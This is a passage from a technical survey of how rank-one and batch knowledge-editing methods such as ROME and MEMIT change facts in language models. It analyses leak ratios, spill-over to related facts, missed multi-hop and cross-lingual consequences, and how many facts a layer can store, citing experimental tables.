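| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The extra sentence does harm even in unedited models, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. The edit itself accounts for the remaining gap, which for ROME is 38 points in GPT-2 XL and 30 in GPT-J. On the original CounterFact, these gaps are 2 and 4 points.

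Comparing the columns helps locate the cause. Montesquieu's facts survive when his name appears alone, so the leak at his own key must be small, and a sentence in front of his name is unlikely to make it ten times larger. The longer prompt adds the key at the end of "Darrieux", where the edit acts at nearly full strength. But it also adds the word "English", which the edited model might be more inclined than the original to copy. The Obama example doesn't have this problem, because only the Louvre appears in the prompt, though it is a single case.

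Constrained fine-tuning does worse than ROME on the original neighbours but better on the longer prompts. It also generalizes much less well to paraphrases, so part of its advantage may come from writing the new fact more weakly.

CounterFact's pass rule compares only two words, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited models' full distributions over the next word. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the divergence was 22 times larger on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact, while for constrained fine-tuning it was only about 1.3 times larger. The divergence also reflects changes to related words, such as the higher score for "Vatican" after the Louvre edit.

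### What later attention contributes

The linear layer explains why an unwanted vector sits at the subject's last token, and attention determines what the model does with it. The damage can spread in two ways. A head may attend to "Needle" as much as before but read different content there, or the new vector may attract more attention than the old one did, leaving less for the rest of the prompt.

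Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-J after editing layer 5 with ROME. They ran the edited model on neighbour prompts that began with the edited statement, then copied some of its internal outputs into the unedited model. Copying the MLP outputs of six adjacent layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, and copying the attention outputs of six layers lowered it by up to 3.74. The edit as a whole lowered it by 5.26. The two drops add up to more than the total because they come from successive stages of the same process. The edited layer changes the input to later attention layers, so the attention damage is mostly a consequence of the MLP edit.

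They then compared the attention weights of the edited and unedited models. Across prompts, the more these weights had shifted, the more probable the wrong answer was. The correlation was 0.62 for other facts about the subject and 0.49 for neighbours after the edited statement. In the most affected heads, the shift towards the subject's last token predicted the wrong answer's probability better than the shift towards other tokens did.

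Strong edits could produce this correlation by causing both effects independently, so Wang and colleagues also ran an intervention. In ten consecutive layers, they replaced the edited model's attention weights with those of the unedited model, without changing its content. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% in one of the two tests and by 89.6% in the other. Much of the damage therefore depends on how much attention each token gets, and not only on the content at those tokens.

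This also explains why damage need not be proportional to the leak ratio. The linear layer's output changes in exact proportion to the ratio, but an attention head converts token scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. Suppose that four tokens have equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.25, and that the full edit would raise one token's score by 3. That token's weight rises to 0.27 with a leak ratio of 0.03, to 0.60 with a ratio of 0.5, and to 0.87 with a ratio of 1.

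Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis to improve the value search. They compared each head's attention to the subject's last token with the most that any head in the same layer of the unedited model gave it. If a head exceeded that maximum, they penalised changes in its attention weights. With ROME in GPT-J, the pass rate rose from 11.9% to 27.8% for other facts about the subject, and from 30.4% to 49.4% for neighbours tested after the edited statement. Generalization fell from 99.6% to 96.4%.

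The penalty acts only on the value, so the key, the covariance and every leak ratio stay the same. The leak ratio therefore can't explain any of this improvement. But most of the damage to other facts remains. The unedited model scored 79.7% on those facts.

### Keying the edit on the relation

If the token that supplies the key determines which facts an edit changes by mistake, then taking the key from a different token should put different facts at risk. By the end of "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model has processed both the subject and the relation, so the key there should resemble the key at the end of "Pike Place Market is in downtown" more than the key at the end of "The Space Needle was designed by". An edit at that token should therefore leave the model's answer about the tower's architect unchanged but affect its answers about where other subjects are located.

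Liu and colleagues tested this in *Relation Also Knows*. They first repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the subject, and found that only the states at the relation's last token had much effect. This is unsurprising because that token is usually the last in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They then applied a ROME-style edit at that token, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL and layer 18 of GPT-J.

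Their full method, RETS, also protects other subjects. It collects keys $K_r$ at the same position in prompts about other subjects and replaces $C^{-1}k_*$ in ROME's formula with $(C + K_rK_r^T)^{-1}k_*$. The added term penalizes directions used by other subjects, so the edit avoids them. The table gives CounterFact scores in percent.

| Model | Editor | Generalization | Other subjects | Other facts about the subject |
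|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation key, no protection | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | None | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | Relation key, no protection | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |

Without protection, the damage is nearly the opposite of ROME's. The edit leaves most other facts about the subject alone but changes the answers for most other subjects. This is good evidence for the link between keys and damage, although the editing layer changed as well as the token.

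The comparison between the unprotected version and RETS is cleaner because both edit the same layer at the same token and differ in the matrix that determines the leak ratios. Reducing the overlap with other subjects raised the score for those subjects from 35.1% to 68.6% in GPT-2 XL and from 23.7% to 65.5% in GPT-J. But the score for other facts about the edited subject fell by about 8 points in each model, and the automatic fluency measure dropped from 626 to 577 in GPT-2 XL and from 618 to 542 in GPT-J.

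An earlier attempt at relation-keyed editing provides much weaker evidence. Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, asked the model questions of the form "What is the relation between 'a' and 'b' in the sentence?" and edited layer 5 at the word "relation". Success on paraphrases was 41.07% with this edit, 40.71% with ROME at layer 17 and 39.29% with no edit. The difference between the two edits is two of the 560 test items.

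The linear account explains why the new answer hardly carried over to paraphrases. Li and colleagues' sample paraphrase begins "describe the relationship of", which has "relationship" instead of "relation", so the key is probably different. The account also predicts serious spill-over. Every question that begins "What is the relation" has the same key at "relation", so an edit for one pair of entities should push the same answer for every other pair. They didn't test this.

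### Does measured overlap predict measured damage?

A direct test would compute the leak ratio for each of many prompts, record how much each answer changes after the edit, and compare the two. No published study appears to have done this. Existing studies compare averages over groups of prompts or over layers.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between a subject's keys in original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and that ROME's generalization to rephrased prompts fell roughly in parallel. This fits the formula, but other things also change with depth, such as the number of later layers left to use the edit. Yan and colleagues found that renaming a subject, such as writing "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", usually reduced the normalized whitened similarity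 from 1 to below 0.4. Placing the prompt after a long unrelated text reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. An edit may therefore miss some mentions of its own subject while changing facts about a different subject with a similar key.

The group averages support the formula's ordering: neighbours have small leak ratios and are damaged little, while other facts about the edited subject have ratios near 1 and are damaged heavily. Once the ratio is high, the formula is much worse at predicting how often an answer changes. A paraphrase that leaves the text up to the subject unchanged has the same leak ratio as a question about the subject's architect. Yet in Liu and colleagues' test of GPT-2 XL, ROME's new answer won on 96.4% of paraphrases and 58.9% of the unrelated questions. The difference must come from the later layers, which process the relation, and from how strongly the model predicted each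 original answer before the edit. A per-prompt study would need to include both factors and use subjects such as Jordan and Bryant, whose keys overlap enough for the formula to predict visible damage.

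## Which consequences of a new fact does an edit miss?

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, many other facts would change too. For example, the river running through its city would be the Tiber, and Paris would have a different tallest structure. Anyone who heard about the move could infer most of these changes, but a rank-one edit misses them because it changes the layer's output only at keys that overlap with the edited one.

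Suppose ROME writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" at the end of "Tower". The edited model can miss a consequence of this fact because no token in the prompt has a high leak ratio, or because the later layers don't derive the answer from "Rome".

| Prompt after the edit | Answer if the move were real | Does the edited key appear? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" | Rome | Yes |
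| "The tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built is in" | Rome | No |
| "La tour Eiffel se trouve à" | Rome | Only if the French name has a similar key |
| "The iron tower in Rome is called the" | Eiffel Tower | No |
| "The river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's city is the" | Tiber | Yes, but the answer needs a second fact |
| "The tallest structure in Paris is" | Another building | No |

### The reversed statement

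Meng and colleagues listed as a limitation that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. In informal tests on GPT-2 after the Eiffel Tower edit, a prompt about Rome that did not name the tower led to text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still led to the Eiffel Tower. The key at "Rome" differs from the key at "Tower", and the edit barely changed the output at "Rome". This fits Guo, Mao and Guo's finding in LLaDA, where only 8% of the edit's change carried over to reversed questions.

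The reversed statement may also need a different value. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, compared several wordings of 21 facts that can be turned round, such as a country and its capital. Let $r_1$ be the change that an edit makes at its own key, and let $r_2$ be the change that an edit made directly in another wording would make at that wording's key. They split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

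$$r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}.$$

The length of $r_2^{\perp}$ relative to $r_1$ was 0.72 for an English paraphrase and 0.83 for the reversed statement. The difference is statistically significant, but the paraphrase figure is a reason for caution, because edits often carry over to paraphrases even though the value search would have found a very different vector for them. Many vectors can make the later layers output the same answer, so a mismatch between two vectors does not show that one would fail in place of the other.

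### Other names for the same subject

The edit should also apply when a prompt refers to the tower by another name, but another name can produce a quite different key, as with "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia". The model's keys don't always follow meaning. In the same informal tests, an edit that changed what cheese comes from did not affect "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes changed the answers for particular cheeses. Such a change could be a welcome consequence or the unwanted spread described in the previous section, depending on the edit.

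Edits carry over even less well to prompts that describe the subject instead of naming it. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, GPT-2 still gave French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. To use the new fact, the model would have to identify her from the description before the edited layer, and represent her there much as it does when the prompt names her. If it identifies her only in later layers, it has already passed the layer that stores the new fact.

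### Other languages

Verma and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether edits carry over to other languages. They edited Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-3 4B in English, then asked about the same facts in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They scored success by the CounterFact rule.

The clearest results for Llama on CounterFact came from AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that confines its changes to key directions that existing text hardly uses. After edits made in English, efficacy was 97.0% in English and 89.6% in German, but 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. ROME's scores are much harder to interpret, because it reached only 50.8% in English, where it usually scores close to 100%, and did better in German (72.6%).

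They measure how much of an edit reaches another language with the leak ratio, using the translated subject's key in place of $k$. For ROME at layer 20 of Llama, the ratio was 0.21 for German and below 0.1 for the other languages. Under the linear account, editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower in English should therefore have little effect on the answer to a question about it in Chinese.

Verma and colleagues then tried to raise the ratio. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 so that a subject's names in different languages produced similar internal states, and repeated the ROME edits.

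| Language | Leak ratio before | Leak ratio after | Efficacy before (%) | Efficacy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

The ratio rose greatly in every language, but efficacy improved only in Urdu and Chinese. In German, where the ratio quadrupled, efficacy fell by 11 points. This counts against the idea that a similar key is enough for a new fact to carry over. The test is confounded, though, because the fine-tuning changed the model as well as the keys, and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another.

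Verma and colleagues explain the result with the values. Measured against the change that an edit in the other language would make, the squared error left by the English edit is

$$\frac{\|r_2 - \ell\, r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \ell)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the leak ratio. For German before the fine-tuning, the first term was about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. Better keys can reduce only the first term, so they can remove less than a tenth of the error. But this error is a poor guide to whether an edit carries over. Its correlation with the advantage of editing directly in the other language was only 0.11 to 0.22, and the paraphrase comparison shows that a large error can be harmless.

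### Consequences that need a second fact

The question about the Eiffel Tower's river is called a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts, the new one about the tower and an old one about Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether related facts up to two hops away change after a single edit. In its tests, prominent editors often failed to make the related facts consistent with the new one.

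Longer chains appear in Zhong, Wu and colleagues' *MQuAKE* (2023), whose questions need up to four facts. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one part of the benchmark has 1,000 cases for each length of two, three and four hops. Another has 1,868 cases based on facts that change over time, with one edit per case. Each case includes its question in three wordings.

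In the test cases about changing facts, Zhong and colleagues found that every method except fine-tuning made GPT-J recall the edited facts almost perfectly. Yet the edited models answered far fewer multi-hop questions correctly than the unedited model did. Prompting them to write out intermediate steps improved their answers substantially, so the new fact was available, but the models struggled to use it without writing out the steps.

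The linear account predicts different problems depending on which step uses the new fact. In the river question, the edited key appears, and later layers must turn the new value into "Tiber". In "Which city contains the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built?", the new fact is used in the second step, and the edited subject never appears. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* separates these cases in GPT-J, with 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second. Asking about each step separately makes it possible to distinguish a failure to combine the two facts from a failed edit.

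ROME does very badly when the question doesn't mention the edited subject. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) wrote 38 realistic new facts into Qwen3-32B, such as the appointment of a fictional prime minister of Japan. They kept only test cases where the unedited model could answer the multi-hop question using the old facts. After ROME edits, the model correctly answered 90.3% of direct questions, 37.7% of paraphrases and 3.0% of multi-hop questions. One multi-hop question asked for the head of government of Konishi Yukinaga's country of citizenship, without mentioning Japan. The model wrote only a final answer, so the key at "Japan" could not appear.

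These edits were all in the model together, which probably lowered the scores for reasons other than missing keys.

### When the model writes out the steps

A chatbot can avoid some of these failures by writing down the first step. Once it has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it can use the key at "Rome" to retrieve the river from weights that the edit barely changed. This replaces the internal chain with two ordinary lookups.

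In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models do this without special prompting. They made one counterfactual edit at a time, asked multi-hop questions in each model's normal chat format, and let the model answer freely. Another language model then rated the quality of each answer's reasoning from the new fact on a scale of 0 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

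| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

These scores are much better than the earlier results suggest. For ROME in Qwen3.5, 56.7% of answers received the top rating and 24.2% received zero. Among correct answers, 81.3% gave the first step before the second. The older kind of test compares the probabilities of two answers directly after the question. In that test, the same edited model gave the edit's new object a higher probability than the right answer on 30.2% of multi-hop prompts. For example, it would favor "Rome" when asked for the river in the Eiffel Tower case.

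The ratings may overstate how well the editing methods work. The scoring rules reward reasoning from the new fact and give partial credit when the second step is weak, so a score of 65.8 doesn't mean that the model answered 65.8% of questions correctly. Human ratings of 100 answers agreed closely with the automatic ones, but the human raters used the same rules. One published example also can't show whether the model used the old fact or the new one, because the edit changes a language from English to German and the question asks for the language family, which is the same for both.

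Ye and colleagues also argue that an edit request can't determine the answers to multi-hop questions. Infinitely many models answer "Rome" to the edited prompt but disagree about the river, so the result depends on the editing method and on what the model could already do. Small implementation choices, such as the learning rate, can also matter. MEMIT's usual learning rate for the value search produced vectors of abnormal length. Lowering it restored normal lengths and made the edits work better than a more elaborate method that constrains how the model recalls the new fact. Some missed consequences may therefore come from an unusual value rather than from the key.

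Writing out steps doesn't always help. When Gao and colleagues let the edited Qwen3-32B reason step by step, ROME's success dropped from 90.3% to 5.3% on direct questions and from 3.0% to 0.9% on multi-hop questions. Their test differed from Ye and colleagues' in the model, the scoring and the number of edited facts in the model at once, so it is unclear which of these caused the different results.

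A longer answer also gives an edited model more chances to revert to the old fact. Ye and colleagues show a failed answer in which the model first gives the new fact, then retracts it and answers from the old one. Gao and colleagues saw the same in a model trained with their own method. It recalled a false marriage, called it fictional and went back to its earlier knowledge. In these cases at least, the new fact had not replaced the old one.

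### Teaching a fact through its consequences

Gao and colleagues wanted the model to be able to reason with a new fact from the start. For each fact, they generated a short news story explaining the change and had the model write several dozen questions that require combining the fact with something it had already learned. For a new British prime minister, one question was who leads the country where Shakespeare was born.

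They then trained a copy of the model to answer as the original did when given the story. The copy received the story only 10% of the time, so it had to learn the content. The training adjusted small low-rank additions to the copy's weights.

Two comparison methods show how much the questions contribute. One fine-tuned the model on answers to reworded direct questions. The other used the same training with stories, but with only direct questions. The scores are percentages, measured when the model gives only a final answer.

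| Method | New facts: paraphrase | New facts: multi-hop | MQuAKE: paraphrase | MQuAKE: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 52.5 | 11.7 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100.0 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 23.7 |
| Stories and direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 99.3 | 36.0 |
| Stories and multi-hop questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 96.6 | 89.0 |

For the realistic new facts, most of the improvement over ROME came from ordinary fine-tuning. Multi-hop questions mattered much more on MQuAKE, whose false facts often contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Replacing the stories with bare statements lowered both recall and multi-hop accuracy.

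The results don't show that the trained model derives consequences in general. Many training questions had the same form as the test questions, with a known fact leading to the new one, so training may just have stored the new answer under many more keys. The model still scored 94.1% when the test questions took unfamiliar forms, such as filling in a blank, but these asked for the same consequences. A better test used 32 questions that combined two or three new facts. The model answered 71.9% of them correctly when it had to answer directly and 99.0% when it could reason first.

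### Do the misses count against the memory account?

A pretrained model can retrieve the Eiffel Tower's location from its English name, its French name, a description or a question about Paris. Changing the value at one key leaves most of these routes unchanged. On one reading, this means no single key-value pair can be the model's knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

If MLP layers work as lookup tables, an edit should miss these consequences. Pretraining would also tend to store the two directions of a fact separately. When a left-to-right model learns to predict "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", gradient descent changes the output matrix at the keys of the words before "Paris", including "Tower". It changes the matrix at the key for "Paris" only in response to errors in predicting later words. To learn to answer a question about Paris with the tower, the model needs text that mentions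 Paris first.

Pretraining may have stored some consequences as separate facts too. A model trained on text saying that the Eiffel Tower stands beside the Seine can name the river without using the tower's city, so an edit to the city would not be expected to change that answer. The drop that Zhong and colleagues found after editing is therefore not clear evidence that unedited models chain facts internally. Even the unedited Qwen3.5 wrote out the steps for 75% of the multi-hop questions it answered correctly.

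The lookup reading explains the reversed statements and distant languages well, because the measured leak ratios there are close to zero. It explains less well the cases where the edited key does appear, such as the river question, or where German keys became similar and efficacy still fell. Those cases depend on whether later layers can use the written value.

Fine-tuning on direct questions gives the best reason to doubt that a learned fact is stored as a single key–value pair. With the realistic new facts, it scored 86.5% on multi-hop questions, against 3.0% for ROME, although neither method trained on such questions. If pretraining resembles fine-tuning in this respect, many more prompts can draw on a fact learned in pretraining than on one written by a single edit at the subject's key. The pretrained fact could still be stored as a large set of key–value pairs across many layers. Fine-tuning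 scored only 23.7% on MQuAKE, which suggests that how many prompts can use a new fact depends on how well it fits what the model already knows.

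## How many facts can be written before they interfere?

If pretraining stores each fact as many key–value pairs, the MLP layers must hold an enormous number of them. Batch editing can measure how many new pairs a layer can store. The linear account predicts how much of each new fact the layer will return, given the keys of all the other facts.

### MEMIT's update

ROME requires the layer to return one new value exactly. A large batch can make that requirement impossible to meet, for instance when two facts have the same key. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement with a penalty. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of $N$ new facts, let the columns of $V$ be their values, and let $R = V - WK$ hold the changes that the layer's output needs. MEMIT picks the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

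$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\Delta k\|^2 + \|\Delta K - R\|^2,$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}_k$ runs over keys from ordinary text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the layer's old behaviour counts against errors on the new facts. With $C$ as the average of $kk^T$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda\Delta C + (\Delta K - R)K^T = 0$, and so

$$\Delta = RK^T(\lambda C + KK^T)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying $C$ by a constant made no difference in ROME's formula, but here the size of $\lambda C$ matters. Meng and colleagues used $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J, which gives the old behaviour the weight of 15,000 typical tokens and each new fact the weight of one.

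MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the residual-stream state at the last subject token in layer 8. The change to be written is the difference between that vector and the current state. Layer 3 is edited to supply a sixth of this difference. MEMIT then measures what remains, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. It recomputes the keys at each step because editing one layer changes the input to the layers above.

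### How much of one fact gets written

For a single fact with key $k_*$ and needed change $r$, let $a = k_*^T(\lambda C)^{-1}k_*$. The standard formula for inverting a matrix plus a rank-one term gives

$$\Delta k_* = \frac{a}{1+a}\,r, \qquad \Delta k = \frac{a}{1+a}\,\ell(k)\,r$$

for any other key $k$, where $\ell(k)$ is the leak ratio. A one-fact MEMIT edit to one layer is therefore ROME's edit, scaled down. It writes less of the new fact and spills over less, in the same proportion.

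Over the tokens used to estimate $C$, the average of $k^TC^{-1}k$ is exactly the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. A typical token has $a = 16{,}384/15{,}000 \approx 1.1$, so the edit writes about 52% of the change. Editing six layers writes more of the change than editing one, because later layers write part of what earlier layers left unwritten. If each layer writes 52% of its share of the remaining change and all of it reaches layer 8 unchanged, the total is 79%.

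The keys of subject names may have a larger $a$ than this, since names use rarer directions than most words. Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on 1,000 single CounterFact edits, with both methods confined to one layer. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, their efficacy, generalization and specificity differed by at most 0.2 points. In Llama-2 7B, MEMIT had lower generalization (91.7% against 96.7%) and higher specificity (82.8% against 80.8%), as expected from a smaller written share.

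When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$, specificity and fluency improved while efficacy and generalization fell, which also agrees with the formula. The combined score peaked at a $\lambda$ of around 10,000. Baghel and colleagues raised efficacy by repeating a batch edit, possibly because each repetition writes part of what the previous one left out.

### What happens when keys overlap

For a whole batch, the same algebra gives the change at the edited keys as

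$$\Delta K = R\,G(I+G)^{-1}, \qquad G = K^T(\lambda C)^{-1}K.$$

The diagonal entries of $G$ are the facts' values of $a$, and the off-diagonal entries are the dot products of the whitened keys, divided by $\lambda$. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero, each fact gets only the fraction $a/(1+a)$ of its intended change. Otherwise, the change at one key also includes parts of the changes meant for other keys.

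Suppose two facts each have $a = 9$, so either one alone would be 90% written. The overlap in the table is the leak ratio between their keys. The last column shows the leakage if an editor computes the two updates separately and adds them.

| Overlap | Own change written | Other fact's change leaking in | Leakage with separate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 6% | 45% |
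| 0.9 | 71% | 24% | 81% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 90% |

Solving for both facts together removes most of the leakage at moderate overlap. However, separating similar keys requires larger weights, which disturb ordinary text. At an overlap of 0.9, writing two opposite changes exactly causes ten times the squared disturbance it would with no overlap. If both keys need the same change, that overlap roughly halves the squared disturbance. So it should be easy to move two Seattle landmarks with similar keys to Paris, but hard to move them to different cities.

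### Facts that share a subject

Facts about the same subject can interfere most, because their keys can be identical. If $N$ facts share a key, the formula weights each change by only $a/(1+Na)$, and the layer returns close to the average of all $N$ changes.

In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this with 100 false facts about "John Smith" and 100 facts with the same relations and objects but a different subject for each fact. When all the facts shared a subject, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten, but batch size made almost no difference when the subjects differed. The table gives efficacy at a batch size of 100. MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that produces all the facts about a subject.

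| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, same subject | Merged, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning one layer worked about equally well on both sets, so the relations and objects were not harder to learn for John Smith. The merged version recovers part of the loss, but a single vector apparently cannot produce 100 different answers reliably. Dong and colleagues also varied the average distance between keys in a batch, and success fell as the keys got closer. They measured distance without whitening, so the result supports the formula only in a general way.

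### Exact insertion and the dimension bound

A layer can return any chosen values for $N$ keys only if the keys are linearly independent. It can therefore store at most as many facts exactly as its keys have dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. With that many edits, the new pairs would determine every entry of the output matrix, leaving nothing of the old one. An exact editing method must therefore do serious damage well before it reaches this limit.

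Gupta and colleagues derived the exact version of a batch edit, which they call EMMET. With $D = K^TC^{-1}K$, the update is

$$\Delta = R\,D^{-1}K^TC^{-1},$$

and for one fact it reduces to ROME's. They had suspected that MEMIT's approximate insertion was responsible for the damage to a model's other abilities, and that exact insertion would do less. EMMET and MEMIT instead had nearly identical scores on batches of up to 10,000 facts, and batches of 256 lowered Llama-2's scores on four language-understanding tasks by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness brings no benefit because the key is itself only an average over contexts.

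There is a simpler explanation. Gupta and colleagues found that $D$ was often close to having no inverse, so they added $0.1\,I$ to it. But MEMIT's update can be rewritten as

$$\Delta = R\,(D + \lambda I)^{-1}K^TC^{-1},$$

so adding a constant to the diagonal of $D$ turns EMMET into MEMIT with a different $\lambda$. If EMMET's preservation weight multiplies $C$, as it does in MEMIT, the two updates are the same whenever EMMET's weight is ten times MEMIT's. Gupta and colleagues did find that both methods reached the same peak score, with EMMET needing the larger weight. In GPT-2 XL, moreover, a batch of 10,000 exceeds the 6,400 dimensions, so $D$ cannot have an inverse without the added constant. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about exact insertion.

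### Ten thousand edits in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on up to 10,000 facts in GPT-J. These are the CounterFact scores in percent for 10,000 facts, along with the automatic fluency measure.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
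| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

MEMIT did about as well in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with 97.2% efficacy and a drop in specificity from 81.6% to 70.8%. GPT-J gave the new answer as its top prediction on 96.7% of 10,000 zsRE questions. ROME's edits began to fail at about 32 facts. Writing facts one after another causes damage of its own. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT's specificity also declined steadily when it was applied this way to GPT-J.

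These results show that six layers can hold 10,000 new facts with little loss of efficacy. Specificity fell by 10 points, so the edits damaged existing facts more than new ones. Success depends on more than the number of facts. When Meng and colleagues taught GPT-J the constellations of 289 stars, its accuracy rose only from 53% to 86%.

They also mixed facts from two relations, such as people's citizenship and countries' official languages, in batches of up to 700. Under the linear account, facts about a mix of people and countries might interfere less than facts about people alone. But each mixture scored close to the average of its two relations, whether or not the subjects were alike. A batch of 700 may be too small to reveal a difference in a layer with 16,384 dimensions.

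### How close are the keys of real facts?

Hu and colleagues measured the leak ratio between facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B. They computed the ratio at the last subject token in each layer, for every pair among 128 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most ratios were close to zero, but a few were large.

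Whitening matters for this result. In the last layers of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw keys did not. Liu and colleagues had found nearly perpendicular raw keys in Qwen2.5-7B, so the angles between raw keys probably depend on the model and the layer.

Hu and colleagues then followed the overlap through a series of ROME edits. If fact $i$ needs the change $\delta_i$ when the editor reaches it, the total change at an old key $k_j$ after $n$ edits is

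$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(k_j)\,\delta_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the leak ratio of edit $i$. The sum vanishes if every pair of whitened keys is at right angles. Otherwise, many small leaks can add up to a large one. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates the effect for a plain sum of outer products, where noise relative to signal grows roughly as the number of stored pairs divided by the key dimension. By that estimate, 4,096 facts in a layer of GPT-J would bring noise of about 25%.

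Larger models seem to have less overlap. Hu and colleagues' maps of the ratios became visibly cleaner with model size, and the distributions became more sharply peaked around zero. Their main statistic is kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and they treat a higher value as a sign of less overlap. But halving every ratio would leave kurtosis unchanged, so it can't show by itself how much interference a model will have.

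Hu and colleagues' most striking examples are poor evidence of how much two facts would interfere in practice. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had a leak ratio of 1.00, and the next highest ratio was 0.13. The pairs include Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model binds related facts together, so that editing Mayakovsky's native language would also change Bukovsky's. But the two subjects in every pair end in the same letters or digits, and probably in the same token. GPT-J runs its MLP and attention in parallel, so the first MLP's input depends only on the current token, and two subjects with the same last token get the same key. Editing methods work in higher layers, where the state at the last token also reflects the rest of the name.

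### A looser limit when the answer only has to win

The dimension bound applies to exact values, but an edit counts as a success as long as the new answer wins. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, worked out how many pairs a matrix can store when each key's correct output only has to score higher than all the others. For $p$ pairs of random vectors and a $d \times d$ matrix, the limit for large $d$ is

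$$\frac{p \log p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

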